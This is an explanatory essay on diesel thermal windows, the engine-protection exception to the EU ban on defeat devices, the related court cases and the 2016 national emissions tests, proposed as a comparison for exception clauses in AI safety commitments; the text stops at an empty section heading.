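# Thermal windows and the engine-protection exception after Dieselgate, and what they show about exception clauses in AI safety commitments

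## How diesel cars limit nitrogen oxides, and what a thermal window does

A defeat device is a part or a piece of software that weakens a car's pollution controls in normal driving. Regulation 715/2007, the European Union's emission rules for cars and vans, bans defeat devices but allows one where the car needs it to protect the engine and to run safely. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, many other carmakers turned out to be relying on this engine-protection exception. Their diesel cars turned down an important control on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, whenever the air was colder or hotter than a chosen range, called the thermal window. Some thermal windows excluded temperatures that much of Europe has for months every year.

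Carmakers, regulators and judges have argued ever since about how much the exception allows, and the EU's highest court and the English High Court have given different answers. The same question arises for AI developers, who now publish safety commitments with exception clauses. The diesel exception has a long record of use and litigation to compare these clauses with.

### Nitrogen oxides and exhaust gas recirculation

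A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the injected fuel. Air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen, and at high temperature and pressure some of the two combine into nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, together called nitrogen oxides, or NOx. More heat and more oxygen generally produce more NOx, as the English judge Cockerill (2026) explains in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, her ruling on claims by diesel owners against carmakers. NOx damages health directly and also helps to form ozone and fine particles. The British environment ministry once estimated that nitrogen dioxide had an effect on mortality equivalent to 23,500 deaths a year in the UK, a figure Waksman (2020) quoted in an earlier English case, *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*.

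Heat and oxygen also help the fuel burn completely, so an engine that runs hot with plenty of air makes less soot, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. If engineers cool the combustion to cut NOx, those other pollutants go up.

Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) is designed to make this trade. A valve sends some of the exhaust back to the engine's air intake. This gas contains little oxygen and takes more energy to heat than fresh air, so combustion is cooler and less NOx forms. Many cars also cool the exhaust before it reaches the intake, which strengthens the effect. The usual measure is the EGR rate, the percentage of recirculated gas in everything that enters the cylinder.

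A computer called the engine control unit continuously adjusts the valve, using tables of numbers that the manufacturer sets before the car goes on sale, in a process called calibration. A car of this generation has tens of thousands of these numbers, covering everything from noise to fuel injection. One of them is the temperature at which the car starts to turn EGR down.

With a high EGR rate, the engine uses more fuel, and so emits more carbon dioxide, and it also makes more soot. Modern diesel cars have a particulate filter that catches the soot, but the filter fills up, and the soot has to be burned off every few hundred kilometres. On a long motorway drive the exhaust may be hot enough to do this. Otherwise the control unit uses extra fuel to heat the filter. In the Volkswagen engine that Waksman examined, EGR switched off during this burn and NOx rose. He thought the burns were too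 rare and too short to matter much to a car's average emissions over its life, though a higher EGR rate does make them more frequent. Soot and unburnt fuel also settle inside the EGR system itself, and carmakers justify thermal windows mainly by pointing to these deposits.

Turning EGR down appeals to carmakers because the car uses less fuel, the filter fills more slowly and the valve stays cleaner. The car also emits more NOx, but the driver does not notice.

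Two other systems remove NOx from the exhaust after it has formed. A lean NOx trap holds the gas on a coated surface for between half a minute and a few minutes. The engine then briefly burns a fuel-rich mixture, whose by-products convert the stored NOx into nitrogen, water and carbon dioxide. The trap does not work below about 150 °C. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with NOx on a catalyst to give nitrogen and water. A warm SCR system with enough urea can convert more than 90 per cent of the NOx, but the catalyst typically has to be above 180 °C and the urea tank has to be refilled.

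How much a thermal window matters depends on whether a car has one of these systems behind its EGR. The sample in Cockerill's case contained 20 vehicles, 8 approved under the Euro 5 emission standard and 12 under its stricter successor, Euro 6. All 12 Euro 6 vehicles had a trap, an SCR system or both. The Euro 5 vehicles had neither, so when the software cut EGR, there was no second device to remove the extra NOx.

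### Type approval and the laboratory test

A carmaker needs type approval, a certificate that a model meets the applicable rules, to sell a mass-produced model in the EU. Each member state has an authority that grants it, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), and approval from one authority is valid throughout the EU. If an authority later finds that cars do not conform to the type it approved, for instance because of a prohibited defeat device, it can order corrective measures and, if necessary, withdraw the approval.

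For the cars in dispute, the emissions part of type approval depended on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which a driver follows a set speed pattern with the car on rollers. The pattern has four identical urban phases, with a top speed of 50 km/h, and then one faster phase that briefly reaches 120 km/h. The test lasts a little under 20 minutes and covers 11 km. The laboratory collects the exhaust and calculates average emissions in milligrams per kilometre, so the car may exceed the limit for part of the test as long as the average stays under it. The NOx limit for an ordinary diesel car was 180 mg/km under Euro 5 and 80 mg/km under Euro 6.

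During an NEDC test, the test cell has to be between 20 and 30 °C. Before the test, the car stands for at least six hours in a room in the same temperature range, until its oil and coolant are within two degrees of the room's temperature. Cockerill notes that the air entering the engine during the test is therefore never colder than 17 °C.

EU rules included a separate emissions test at −7 °C but exempted diesel vehicles from it. Instead, the carmaker had to give the approval authority information about how its EGR system worked, including at low temperatures. *GSMB Invest* (2022), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out these rules. Laboratory tests therefore covered diesels only in mild to warm air, and the authority relied on the manufacturer for information about how they behaved in the cold.

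### What Volkswagen did

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars ran their full emission controls only during a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The first doubts about the cars' emissions had come from a team at West Virginia University and its partner, the non-governmental International Council on Clean Transportation. The EPA and the Californian regulator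 investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September Volkswagen admitted using the software. The first accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the eventual American total at about 590,000. In the engine sold in Europe, the EA189, the software met the test by changing the EGR rate, as Waksman describes.

A thermal window responds to air temperature both on the rollers and on the road, so unlike Volkswagen's device, it does not need to detect a test. A car with a window of 15 to 33 °C passes the NEDC at full EGR because the laboratory is always warm. Cockerill distinguished thermal windows from Volkswagen's device. None of the claims before her alleged an identical device, and she warned against assuming that the scandal had already settled the question.

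### The ban and its exceptions

Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device without mentioning cheating. The definition covers "any element of design which senses temperature", speed or any other parameter in order to adjust any part of the emission control system, if the element reduces that system's effectiveness in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use".

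Software that reads the air temperature and closes the EGR valve seems to fit the first part of the definition easily, since temperature is the first parameter listed. Carmakers have contested nearly every element, and some of the defendants before Cockerill argued that the regulation outlaws only true cheat devices. Much of the dispute has been over the last phrase, which concerns normal use. If normal use means roughly what the laboratory test contains, a thermal window that covers the test does not make emission controls less effective in normal use. If it means European roads in all seasons, most thermal windows are defeat devices, and their makers need an exception.

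Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. Point (a), the engine-protection exception, applies when the car needs the device for "protecting the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle". Point (b) covers a device that operates only as needed to start the engine. Point (c) covers a device that operates in conditions that the official emission tests substantially include, so the tests would show its effect.

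Points (b) and (c) have limits that an outsider can check, because starting an engine takes a short time and the test procedures are written down. Point (a) is much looser. It gives no temperature, degree of damage or maximum share of the year, and it leaves unclear whether the engine includes the pipes, valves and coolers that carry the recirculated exhaust. Someone has to judge whether a device is needed, and during type approval the carmaker has the best information about that.

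### A thermal window at work

The *GSMB Invest* case concerned a Volkswagen Caddy, a Euro 5 diesel with the EA189 engine, which the Austrian company GSMB Invest bought from the dealer Auto Krainer in January 2011. According to Waksman, Volkswagen's remedy for owners of this engine was a software change that took about half an hour and removed the test recognition. The Caddy received a Volkswagen software update on 9 May 2017. That December, GSMB Invest asked a court in Klagenfurt to annul the sale, complaining about the updated software and its thermal window.

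The buyer and seller disagreed about what the window was. According to the buyer, the emission control worked fully only when the outside air was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres of altitude. The Klagenfurt court described a linear fall to zero "per 10 °C" beyond those limits. This most naturally means that EGR decreases steadily over ten degrees and then stops, which on the cold side would be at 5 °C.

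Auto Krainer replied that the software measured the temperature of the air entering the engine, not the air outside. Intake air is on average 5 °C warmer, so a threshold of 15 °C in the intake corresponds to 10 °C outdoors. Below that, the seller said, the rate fell gradually and reached zero only at −5 °C.

On the seller's account, the EGR rate falls linearly from full at 10 °C to zero at −5 °C, so the remaining share of full EGR at an outdoor temperature T in that range is (T + 5) ÷ 15. On the buyer's account, the rate falls linearly from full at 15 °C to zero at 5 °C, so the remaining share in that range is (T − 5) ÷ 10.

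| Outdoor temperature | EGR, seller's account (% of full) | EGR, buyer's account (% of full) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 10 °C | 100 | 50 |
| 5 °C | 67 | 0 |
| 2.5 °C | 50 | 0 |
| 0 °C | 33 | 0 |
| −5 °C | 0 | 0 |

At 5 °C, an ordinary winter temperature in Austria, the car still has two thirds of its EGR by the seller's figures and none by the buyer's. The position of the sensor explains only part of this difference. If the buyer's line is shifted down by the five degrees that Auto Krainer claimed, EGR still reaches zero at 0 °C, compared with −5 °C on the seller's line. The rest of the difference arises because EGR falls more steeply with temperature in the buyer's figures.

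Even on the seller's account, a lot of driving falls outside the window. Auto Krainer pointed out that Germany's average annual temperature, 10.4 °C, is just inside it. But that average is less than half a degree above the threshold, so temperatures must be below the threshold for a great many hours, and in midwinter the rate would be reduced for whole days. On the buyer's account, the rate is already down to 54 per cent at that average temperature.

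EGR falls with altitude in the same way. The Klagenfurt court described a linear fall above 1,000 metres "per 250 meters". On the same reading, that leaves half of full EGR at 1,125 metres and none at 1,250 metres, even in mild weather.

These percentages describe EGR, not pollution. NOx does not rise proportionally as EGR falls, and the expert witnesses before Cockerill disagreed about how direct the link is. The Klagenfurt court did state that the Caddy's NOx emissions exceeded the legal limits outside the window. The Court of Justice of the European Union left the factual dispute to that court and took the buyer's figures as its starting point. It ruled in 2022 that such a window is a defeat device, which the exception can excuse only under narrow conditions.

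### Why carmakers wanted a window

Auto Krainer told the court that every manufacturer of Euro 5 diesels used a window like this and that the KBA had accepted it. There is an engineering argument for the practice that does not depend on any wish to deceive.

Exhaust gas carries soot, unburnt fuel, acids and traces of oil. When it meets a cool surface, some of the fuel and acid condenses into a sticky film. Soot particles tend to drift from hot gas towards cooler walls and stick there. Over time, a layer of soot, or a harder varnish that engineers call lacquer, builds up in the valve, the cooler and the inlet passages. The seller, Auto Krainer, and the German government argued that deposits form during recirculation when temperatures are too low or too high.

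Carmakers most fear a jammed valve. A fouled valve responds slowly and may stick. If it sticks open, the engine takes in exhaust gas when it needs fresh air, and it can hesitate, jerk, idle unevenly or stall. Deposits can also make combustion unstable and cause misfires, with a sudden loss of power. Auto Krainer and the German government said that nobody can calculate when a valve will fail, and that it may fail without warning even in a well-maintained car. They gave the example of a driver who loses power while overtaking. Auto Krainer also argued that a blocked valve could cause the particulate filter, and eventually the car, to catch fire.

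Some engines draw the recirculated gas from further down the exhaust, after the particulate filter. Moisture in this gas can condense and erode parts or reach the combustion chamber, and at low temperatures it can freeze.

Cockerill's account of most of these risks comes from the carmakers' own text, which the car owners had not agreed to. She accepted that engineers know about the risks and think about them, but she left open at that stage how serious they are and whether they satisfy the exception. The carmakers' argument is weakest on these two questions. Fouling is slow and happens to some extent in any diesel with EGR, while the dangerous event at the end of it is sudden. A carmaker that wants the exception has to present the whole process as a matter of accident and safety, but a critic will call most of it wear, which more frequent cleaning or replacement could deal with. The parts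 that clog first also belong largely to the emission control system, so the software often switches off a pollution control to protect that same control.

The temperature at which EGR becomes risky also depends on what the manufacturer has fitted. A bypass around the cooler keeps the gas warmer and limits condensation and deposits. Gas taken from after the particulate filter is much cleaner and causes less sooting, but it brings a risk of ice. The German government and Auto Krainer answered that a device can be needed even if the carmaker did not use the best available technology, and that a temperature-dependent EGR system was the state of the art when the authorities approved these cars.

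Carmakers settle such hardware questions early. By the end of 2008, Nissan had fixed the basic design decisions for how one Qashqai, type-approved in 2013, would meet Euro 5. When engineers later chose the temperature at which EGR would be reduced, the risk they were guarding against came partly from choices the company had made years before.

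## How the engine-protection exception was written, 1970s to 2008

The EU took most of its wording on defeat devices from the United States. According to the history in Cockerill's judgment, the US Clean Air Act of 1963 referred to a prohibition on bypassing or defeating emission controls, and by 1972 the EPA had identified a need to ban defeat devices.

### The American rules

Section 86.409-78 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Defeat devices, prohibition*, is a short rule banning defeat devices on motorcycles. Section numbers in the Code's vehicle emissions part usually end with the first model year that a rule covers, so this one applies from model year 1978. It defines a defeat device in almost the same words as the EU regulation, except that it refers to normal "urban" use.

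The motorcycle rule also has the three exceptions that the EU later adopted, with two differences. Its starting exception extends to "warm-up", which would have helped makers of diesels that run poorly when cold, and its protection exception covers the vehicle, not the engine.

In American regulations for cars and trucks, an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) is a part or piece of software that senses conditions such as temperature and adjusts the emission controls. An AECD is lawful in itself. It becomes a defeat device only if it weakens emission control in normal use and no exception covers it. Because the term is neutral, the EPA can ask a manufacturer to list its AECDs without accusing it of anything.

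The American exception usually protects the vehicle, as in the eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, which applies to heavy-duty vehicles from model year 2004. A 1994 rule for engines that manufacturers build into other equipment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defeat devices*, names the engine instead. It still extends beyond the engine, allowing devices that are necessary to protect "the engine (or equipment in which it is installed)".

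### Bernd Lange's amendment and the Council's addition

In June 1996, the European Commission proposed tighter emission limits for cars, after a joint research programme with the oil and car industries. The proposal did not define defeat devices. Bernd Lange, a German centre-left member of the European Parliament, added a definition in a committee report dated 24 March 1997. EUobserver wrote about him in *Meet the man behind the EU's emissions cheating rules*.

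Cockerill quotes the reasons Lange gave a parliamentary inquiry in 2016. Lange said manufacturers were known to be able to recognise the test cycle electronically and adjust their exhaust cleaning to it. Six truck makers, including Volvo and Renault, had used such software in the United States in the early 1990s. He also mentioned EPA inquiries into Honda and Ford in 1998, but these came too late to have prompted an amendment he wrote in 1997. The truck cases fit the dates and support the view that Lange wanted to stop test recognition. The definition the EU adopted is worded more broadly, since it does not mention a test.

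Lange's draft covered a "component" that "measures" a parameter "with a view to" changing the emission controls. The final text instead covered an "element of design" that "senses" a parameter "for the purpose of" changing them. All three replacements are in the American definition, so the negotiations brought the European wording closer to its model.

The protection exception also changed. Lange's version covered only the engine. According to Cockerill, the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, separately added the words about safe operation of the vehicle. A footnote in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/69/EC* (1998) dates Parliament's first opinion to 10 April 1997 and the Council's first common position to 7 October. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, also records a modified Commission proposal published that August. If Cockerill is right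 that the Council added the words, they probably date from the October position.

| Rule | What the exception protects | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| US motorcycles, from model year 1978 | Vehicle | "protecting the vehicle against damage or accident" |
| US engines for other equipment, 1994 | Engine, or the equipment it is in | "necessary to protect the engine (or equipment in which it is installed)" |
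| US heavy-duty vehicles, from model year 2004 | Vehicle | "protecting the vehicle against damage or accident" |
| EU Directive 98/69, 1998 | Engine, with safe operation of the vehicle | "protecting the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle" |
| EU Regulation 715/2007 | Engine, with safe operation of the vehicle | Unchanged |

An EGR valve is part of the vehicle, so a manufacturer relying on the usual American wording does not have to show that it is also part of the engine. European courts have spent a good deal of time considering whether the valve is part of the engine.

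Cockerill treats the Council's words as an alternative ground for a device, though she cites no Council document at that point. The American comparison gives her some support. Lange's draft left out dangers to the car that do not involve the engine, and the Council's words could have been a way to restore them. But the Council wrote "and", while the same provision uses "or" between its three exceptions, so on an ordinary reading a device has to meet both conditions. European and English judges have since reached opposite conclusions.

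The directive became law in October 1998. UN Regulation No 83, a parallel set of emission rules that many countries apply, has essentially the same definition and exceptions.

### The move into Regulation 715/2007

In the 1998 directive the exceptions were part of the definition. An element of design that met one of them "may not be considered a defeat device", so the ban did not apply to it. Regulation 715/2007 separated the exceptions from the definition. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device without reference to justification, Article 5(2) bans such devices, and the exceptions lift the ban. A carmaker that relies on engine protection therefore has a defeat device and must justify it. Cockerill drew on this structure when she held that carmakers must prove that an exception applies. Most of the lead defendants had argued that car owners must prove that none did.

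The protection wording did not change in 2007. The legislators knew by then that the laboratory test was a poor guide to emissions on the road. In the regulation's recitals, they asked the Commission to keep the test under review and to consider portable measuring equipment and limits that a car must not exceed in any conditions. The recitals also call for ambitious NOx limits without giving up the diesel's advantage in fuel consumption, and carmakers have since cited this balance to argue for a generous reading of the rules. The legislators still did not define how much danger justifies a device, or require carmakers to tell anyone that they were using the exception.

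### What American applicants had to disclose

In the United States, a manufacturer had to justify any device that weakened emission control before it could sell the vehicle. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), in a section numbered for the 1994 model year, requires an application for certification to describe every AECD in detail and to give a detailed justification for each one that makes emission control less effective. The EPA can reject the justification in light of currently available technology, and can then refuse the application because the vehicle contains a defeat device. The manufacturer also has to submit a signed-off statement of compliance.

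Under these rules, a manufacturer with a 15 to 33 °C thermal window would have had to list it and explain why EGR could not continue at 10 °C. The EPA could then have asked whether a cooler bypass, or taking the exhaust gas from after the particulate filter, would have solved the problem. The American exception covers more than the European one, but it is harder to claim because the applicant has to defend its choice of hardware as well as its software.

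The EPA can also investigate on its own initiative, and it may test heavy-duty vehicles anywhere, in any driving conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use. According to the eCFR, the manufacturer must then satisfy the agency that the design does not weaken emission control in those conditions, or that an exception applies. A similar provision in another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the manufacturer to show that its design does not "unnecessarily reduce" the emission control achieved in the official tests.

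These duties depend on honest applicants, and they did not stop Volkswagen. But when applicants must list every device, leaving one out is itself a breach, and the regulator can prove it without settling whether the engine needed protection.

European carmakers had no comparable general duty until 2016. The European Parliament's inquiry into the scandal noted that they did not have to disclose or justify their emission strategies, whereas makers of heavy-duty vehicles did. Parltrack's summary of the inquiry adds that such a duty would have made checking for defeat devices easier. Before 2016, a carmaker could decide for itself that a thermal window met the exception and submit the car for the laboratory test.

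### What Article 3(9) required

The one partial exception to this silence concerned cold weather. During the drafting of the 1998 directive, Parliament's environment committee complained that it was unrealistic to prepare cars for the test at 20 to 22 °C. "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle," it wrote in its explanatory statement, and the result was cars that did very well in the test but polluted far more in the cold. The committee was thinking mainly of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from petrol cars, whose catalysts do little until they are hot. It wanted a cold test with emission limits.

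Article 3(9) of Regulation 692/2008, the Commission's detailed rules for implementing Regulation 715/2007, exempted diesels from the later test at −7 °C. Instead, it gave carmakers two duties to inform the approval authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the article as amended in 2011.

The first duty concerned devices that remove NOx from the exhaust, such as a trap or an SCR system. The carmaker had to show that the device became hot enough to work efficiently within 400 seconds of a cold start at −7 °C, about a third of the length of the laboratory test. If the carmaker's information did not show this, the authority had to refuse approval.

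The second duty was to explain how the EGR system operated, "including its functioning at low temperatures", and to describe any effects on emissions. Article 3(9) set no minimum temperature or rate for EGR, and its explicit ground for refusal applied only to the exhaust device. Yet EGR was the main control on NOx in Euro 5 diesels without a trap or SCR system.

The regional court in Klagenfurt that heard the dispute over the Volkswagen Caddy took a stricter view. It reasoned that Article 3(9) puts the burden of proof on the carmaker, and that a thermal window that does not meet the article's conditions cannot be lawful. This stretches the text, because the 400-second condition concerns the exhaust device. A carmaker could even use the article in its own defence, arguing that a regulator that asks how EGR works in the cold presumably expects it to work differently then. The reply is that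 a duty to describe something does not make it lawful, and that the Commission's implementing rules could not widen an exception that Parliament and the Council had written.

### What the authorities did with the information

There is little direct evidence of how approval authorities used the EGR descriptions. According to L24's *Car emissions*, the parliamentary inquiry concluded that national authorities ran only the standard approval tests and that none had suspected or searched for defeat devices. Most member states did no extra testing to find out why emissions were so much higher on the road than in the laboratory, although governments and the Commission had known of the gap for more than a decade.

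Auto Krainer, the seller in the Caddy case, maintained that the KBA had known about thermal windows and accepted them, which may be true. It also said that the KBA had reviewed Volkswagen's software update and found no harm to the durability of the pollution controls. But Auto Krainer had an interest in this account, and it does not show that anyone at the KBA had studied the EGR strategy when it first approved such cars. After the Volkswagen scandal, the KBA tested diesels from many manufacturers and asked each company to explain its emission strategy. These questions suggest that the KBA did not fully know which strategies were in use, although it may not have held the files for some models because other countries had approved them.

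If authorities suspected nothing, their inaction is understandable but hard to excuse, since EU law had banned defeat devices since 1998 and Article 3(9) required carmakers to describe precisely the system in question. If they knew about the windows and thought them lawful, disclosure alone would not have changed much. Both explanations may be true, for different countries and years.

Either way, an authority had little to gain from asking questions. A carmaker can seek approval in any member state and pays for the work, so an authority that demanded proof of engine damage at 10 °C risked losing the applicant and its fees to another country. The same cars could still have been driven on its own roads with a foreign certificate, so its strictness would have reduced pollution only if the other authorities had been equally strict.

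It would also have had a weak case, because the exception set no threshold. Even the emission figures on the approval certificate depended partly on the carmaker, because authorities adjusted the laboratory result for soot burn-off and ageing using information from the manufacturer, such as the distance a car travels between burns. An official who rejected a carmaker's claim that its engine needed protection would have had to contradict the company's engineers with data that only the company had.

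These incentives plausibly explain the authorities' passivity, but they do not prove that any authority approved a car to keep a customer. The inquiry would have found much the same if officials had lacked staff or expertise, or had simply trusted the industry.

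## The 2016 government tests and the carmakers' engine-protection answers

After Volkswagen's admission in September 2015, Germany, the UK and France tested diesel cars from many other companies. Germany and the UK published their results in April 2016 and France in July. A committee of the European Parliament examined how the authorities had handled the affair and reported in 2017.

The governments were mainly looking for software that recognises the official test. British investigators found none outside the Volkswagen group, and French investigators found no device they could prove illegal. But cars from nearly every company emitted far more NOx outdoors than in the laboratory. When officials asked why, most companies said their engines needed protection.

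### How the governments tested

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up an inquiry commission on 22 September 2015. According to the ministry's interim report, *Bericht der Untersuchungskommission* (BMVI, 2015), its members were ministry officials and the president of the KBA, with support from an engine specialist at the Technical University of Munich. The KBA's president was therefore helping to examine cars his own authority had approved.

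Two days later the KBA received instructions to test other companies' diesels too, as the government later told the German parliament, the Bundestag. It took 56 measurements on 53 Euro 5 and Euro 6 models, according to a Bundestag research paper (2016). Volkswagen admitted to the commission that some of its diesels approved in the EU also contained illegal defeat devices, and supplied a list of them.

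The KBA's internal note *Information an Herrn Sts O zur Erstellung eines Berichts zur Abgasüberprüfungskampagne* describes the measurements. The KBA repeated the standard laboratory test to check the approval figures and also ran cars on rollers in air at 10 °C. On the road, it drove cars in a pattern close to the laboratory cycle and in ordinary driving.

A roller test at 10 °C could miss a thermal window. According to Auto Krainer, the updated Caddy runs EGR at full strength until the outside air falls below 10 °C, so it would have passed this test without leaving its window. Members of the Bundestag asked why nobody had run the cycle in colder air, since German winter temperatures stay below that level. Only the road tests could have exposed such a window, provided the day was cold enough.

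The British programme covered 37 models, 18 approved under Euro 5 and 19 under Euro 6. Investigators took the cars from hire fleets so that no manufacturer could prepare them, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016). They ran the official laboratory test, then varied it by starting with a warm engine, running the cycle twice in a row, or putting the fast section first. They also drove the cycle on a test track and took each car on a 90-minute route through towns, countryside and motorways.

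Putting the fast section of the test first exposed Volkswagen's software. A Skoda, a Volkswagen group car, emitted little NOx when the sections came in the usual order and much more when the order changed. No other company's cars showed this difference.

France tested 86 vehicles, all but one of them diesels. The Commission indépendante's *Contrôle des émissions de polluants atmosphériques et de CO2* (2016) is the final report of a panel that included members of parliament, consumer and environmental groups, ministries and research institutes. Its three tests each departed a little from the official one:

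- In the laboratory, technicians ran the normal cycle but changed details that software might look for. They altered the position of the bonnet, turned all four wheels and briefly engaged reverse gear.
- They ran the cycle again with a warm engine and a different urban section, and then compared emissions in the unchanged faster section.
- They drove the cycle on a track with portable measuring equipment.

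In the track test, the French panel counted a result as abnormal only if it was more than five times the legal limit, or 900 mg/km for a Euro 5 car and 400 mg/km for a Euro 6 car. It based this threshold on earlier measurements by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had found that Euro 6 cars emitted about seven times the limit on average. A Euro 5 Toyota Yaris that emitted 782 mg/km, more than four times the limit, therefore counted as normal.

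### What they found

In Germany, 22 of the 53 cars had high NOx readings without a sufficient technical explanation, according to *KBA report to exhaust scandal* (2016), a rough English translation of an article in the newspaper Die Welt. The commission sorted the cars into groups, and the government confirmed to the Bundestag that Group II contained the Opel models that journalists and an environmental group had accused in May 2016 of having illegal devices. Members of parliament described Group II as the cars whose thermal windows the government considered doubtful.

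The Group I cars had less conspicuous results, but not all of them met the limit on the road. *NOx Testergebnisse Gruppe1* (2017), a compilation from the German report by the website Kfz-Rueckrufe.de, lists a new Golf 1.6 with the EA288 engine, the successor to the EA189, at 196 mg/km in a road test. That is 2.45 times the Euro 6 limit of 80 mg/km. Two other EA288 cars, an Audi A3 and a Passat, stayed just under the limit.

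In the UK, every Euro 5 car passed the official laboratory test, allowing for a 5 per cent tolerance. On the road, the Euro 5 cars averaged 1,135 mg/km of NOx and the Euro 6 cars 500 mg/km, both more than six times the limit. The worst were a Vauxhall Insignia at 1,881 mg/km under Euro 5 and a Peugeot 3008 at 1,104 mg/km under Euro 6, according to AM Online's *All manufacturers breach NOx levels in real world emissions tests* (2016).

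In one comparison, the investigators drove the same speed pattern on rollers and on the track, with the engine equally warm both times. Euro 5 cars emitted on average more than five times as much NOx on the track. The measuring equipment and a passenger added about 220 kg, but the department calculated that this raised NOx by 10 per cent at most. The way laboratories set the resistance of the rollers may explain more of the difference than the added weight does. Cars tested on the track in colder air generally emitted more, and the department concluded that temperature was a significant factor.

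In France, 28 of the 86 vehicles exceeded five times the limit on the track. An Opel Zafira approved under Euro 6 emitted 68 mg/km in the modified laboratory test and 939 mg/km on the track, where the air was between 6 and 8 °C. In the laboratory, a Jeep Cherokee emitted 126 mg/km in the faster section of the cycle in the first test, and 1,392 mg/km when technicians repeated that section after a warm start and a different urban section. Cold air cannot explain this elevenfold rise, because both measurements came from the laboratory.

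The French panel did not see any car's source code, so it could not say for certain whether the vehicles contained test-recognition software. In August 2016 the Financial Times reported that the panel's published findings had omitted important details about Renault, in which the French state was a shareholder. According to DieselNet's summary of the article, *France may have protected Renault in diesel emission probe* (2016), these details suggested that one Renault diesel could detect the official test. This is a newspaper allegation, and the published French tables cannot settle it.

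### How the carmakers explained the results

Before testing began, every manufacturer outside the Volkswagen group with emissions approvals from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency assured the agency that it had not used prohibited defeat devices. Companies later told the British investigators that they reduced EGR in cold air. Both answers can be true if the engine-protection exception covers the reduction, because the assurance ruled out only prohibited devices, and a company could give it while still using a defeat device that the exception allowed.

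The French panel questioned eleven carmakers and published a summary of each hearing. The limits and reasons in the table below come from those summaries, except in the row on the updated Volkswagen engine. Where the table has no figure, the summary has none either.

| Carmaker | Limit on the emission control | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel | EGR reduced in cold air | Deposits, with risks to reliability and safety | Voluntary software update for Euro 6 cars with SCR; German recall |
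| Nissan | EGR reduced when intake air is below 17 °C | Soot, varnish and condensation, which can jam the valve or break the engine | No change to existing cars |
| Renault | EGR reduced according to intake temperature; NOx trap cleaned only in certain speed ranges | Deposits and breakdowns, after many customer complaints in the mid-2000s | Recall of over 15,000 cars for a software fault; voluntary update for other Euro 6 cars |
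| Fiat Chrysler | EGR reduced when intake air is cold, and in driving with a warm engine, especially at low average speed | Deposits and an overloaded particulate filter, which could overheat | Voluntary update for Euro 6 cars |
| Mercedes | EGR limited by temperature thresholds and other conditions | Unstable cold combustion, diluted engine oil, deposits | No measure in France; German recall |
| Peugeot-Citroën | EGR available, sometimes at a lower rate, from about −10 to 55 °C at the air filter, if the coolant is warm enough | Misfires in extreme cold; sticking and deposits in extreme heat | No change to existing cars |
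| Toyota | Controls on the Auris active from 0 to 40 °C and up to 2,500 m | Condensation and deposits | None; no abnormal NOx result |
| Ford | EGR outside its best range at high engine load | Turbocharger limits, unstable combustion, soot and heat | No update possible, according to Ford |
| Volvo | None described | Blamed gear choice in the test and sulphur in the NOx trap | None |
| BMW | None described; emissions calibrated well beyond the laboratory cycle | Not applicable | None; no abnormal NOx result |
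| Volkswagen, after the update | According to the buyer in *GSMB Invest*, EGR reduced outside 15–33 °C and above 1,000 m | Deposits, according to the seller | KBA approved the update |

The first seven companies in the table acknowledged limits that depended on temperature and defended them as engine protection. Ford made a similar defence for high load. BMW and Volvo didn't make this defence because they described no thermal window. Volkswagen gave the French panel no specific explanation for its results and said that it was carrying out the recall the KBA had requested. It also sent the panel's members a letter beforehand reminding them of the law.

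Nissan's figure of 17 °C is also the minimum temperature that Cockerill gives for air entering the engine during the official test. If that is right, a car could run EGR normally throughout the laboratory test and start to reduce it as soon as the air was any colder. This does not prove that Nissan took its limit from the test, because engineers who developed an engine for laboratory conditions may have less evidence about how it behaves at lower temperatures. But the test's minimum temperature does not determine when condensation and soot form, so Nissan would need engine data to justify setting the limit there.

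Opel told the French panel that it already used other driving cycles in development but had kept the air at 20 °C. Volvo was working to extend EGR over a wider range, which it said the official cycle did not require. The panel concluded that most manufacturers seemed to have designed their cars around the laboratory conditions.

Opel's explanation was also incomplete. The Zafira had an SCR system as well as EGR, so deposits in the EGR system cannot by themselves explain why so much NOx left the exhaust. Cold can make SCR less effective, but a Citroën C4 Picasso with both systems emitted 209 mg/km on the track at 4 to 8 °C, less than a quarter of the Zafira's figure. Opel promised to reduce its excess emissions at 5 °C by a factor of two to four with new software.

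That promise, and a similar one from Renault, weakened the companies' case. Renault said it would let EGR run fully over a wider temperature range on future vehicles, and that new settings, including more frequent cleaning of the NOx trap, would halve NOx emissions. If new settings could do that, the old ones had probably restricted emissions controls more than the engine required. The French panel drew this inference, and thought companies sometimes invoked the exceptions well before reaching a physical limit, either out of caution or because they had not reassessed old reliability problems as engines improved.

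Opel and Renault could reply that engineers need time to establish that a wider range is safe. Renault said it had tested the new settings for endurance and reliability until July 2016, and Opel also planned a long validation period. But a limit that is reasonable when a company sets it can become unnecessary a few years later, and the exception has no provision for reviewing the limit when the evidence changes.

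### Whether everyone did it

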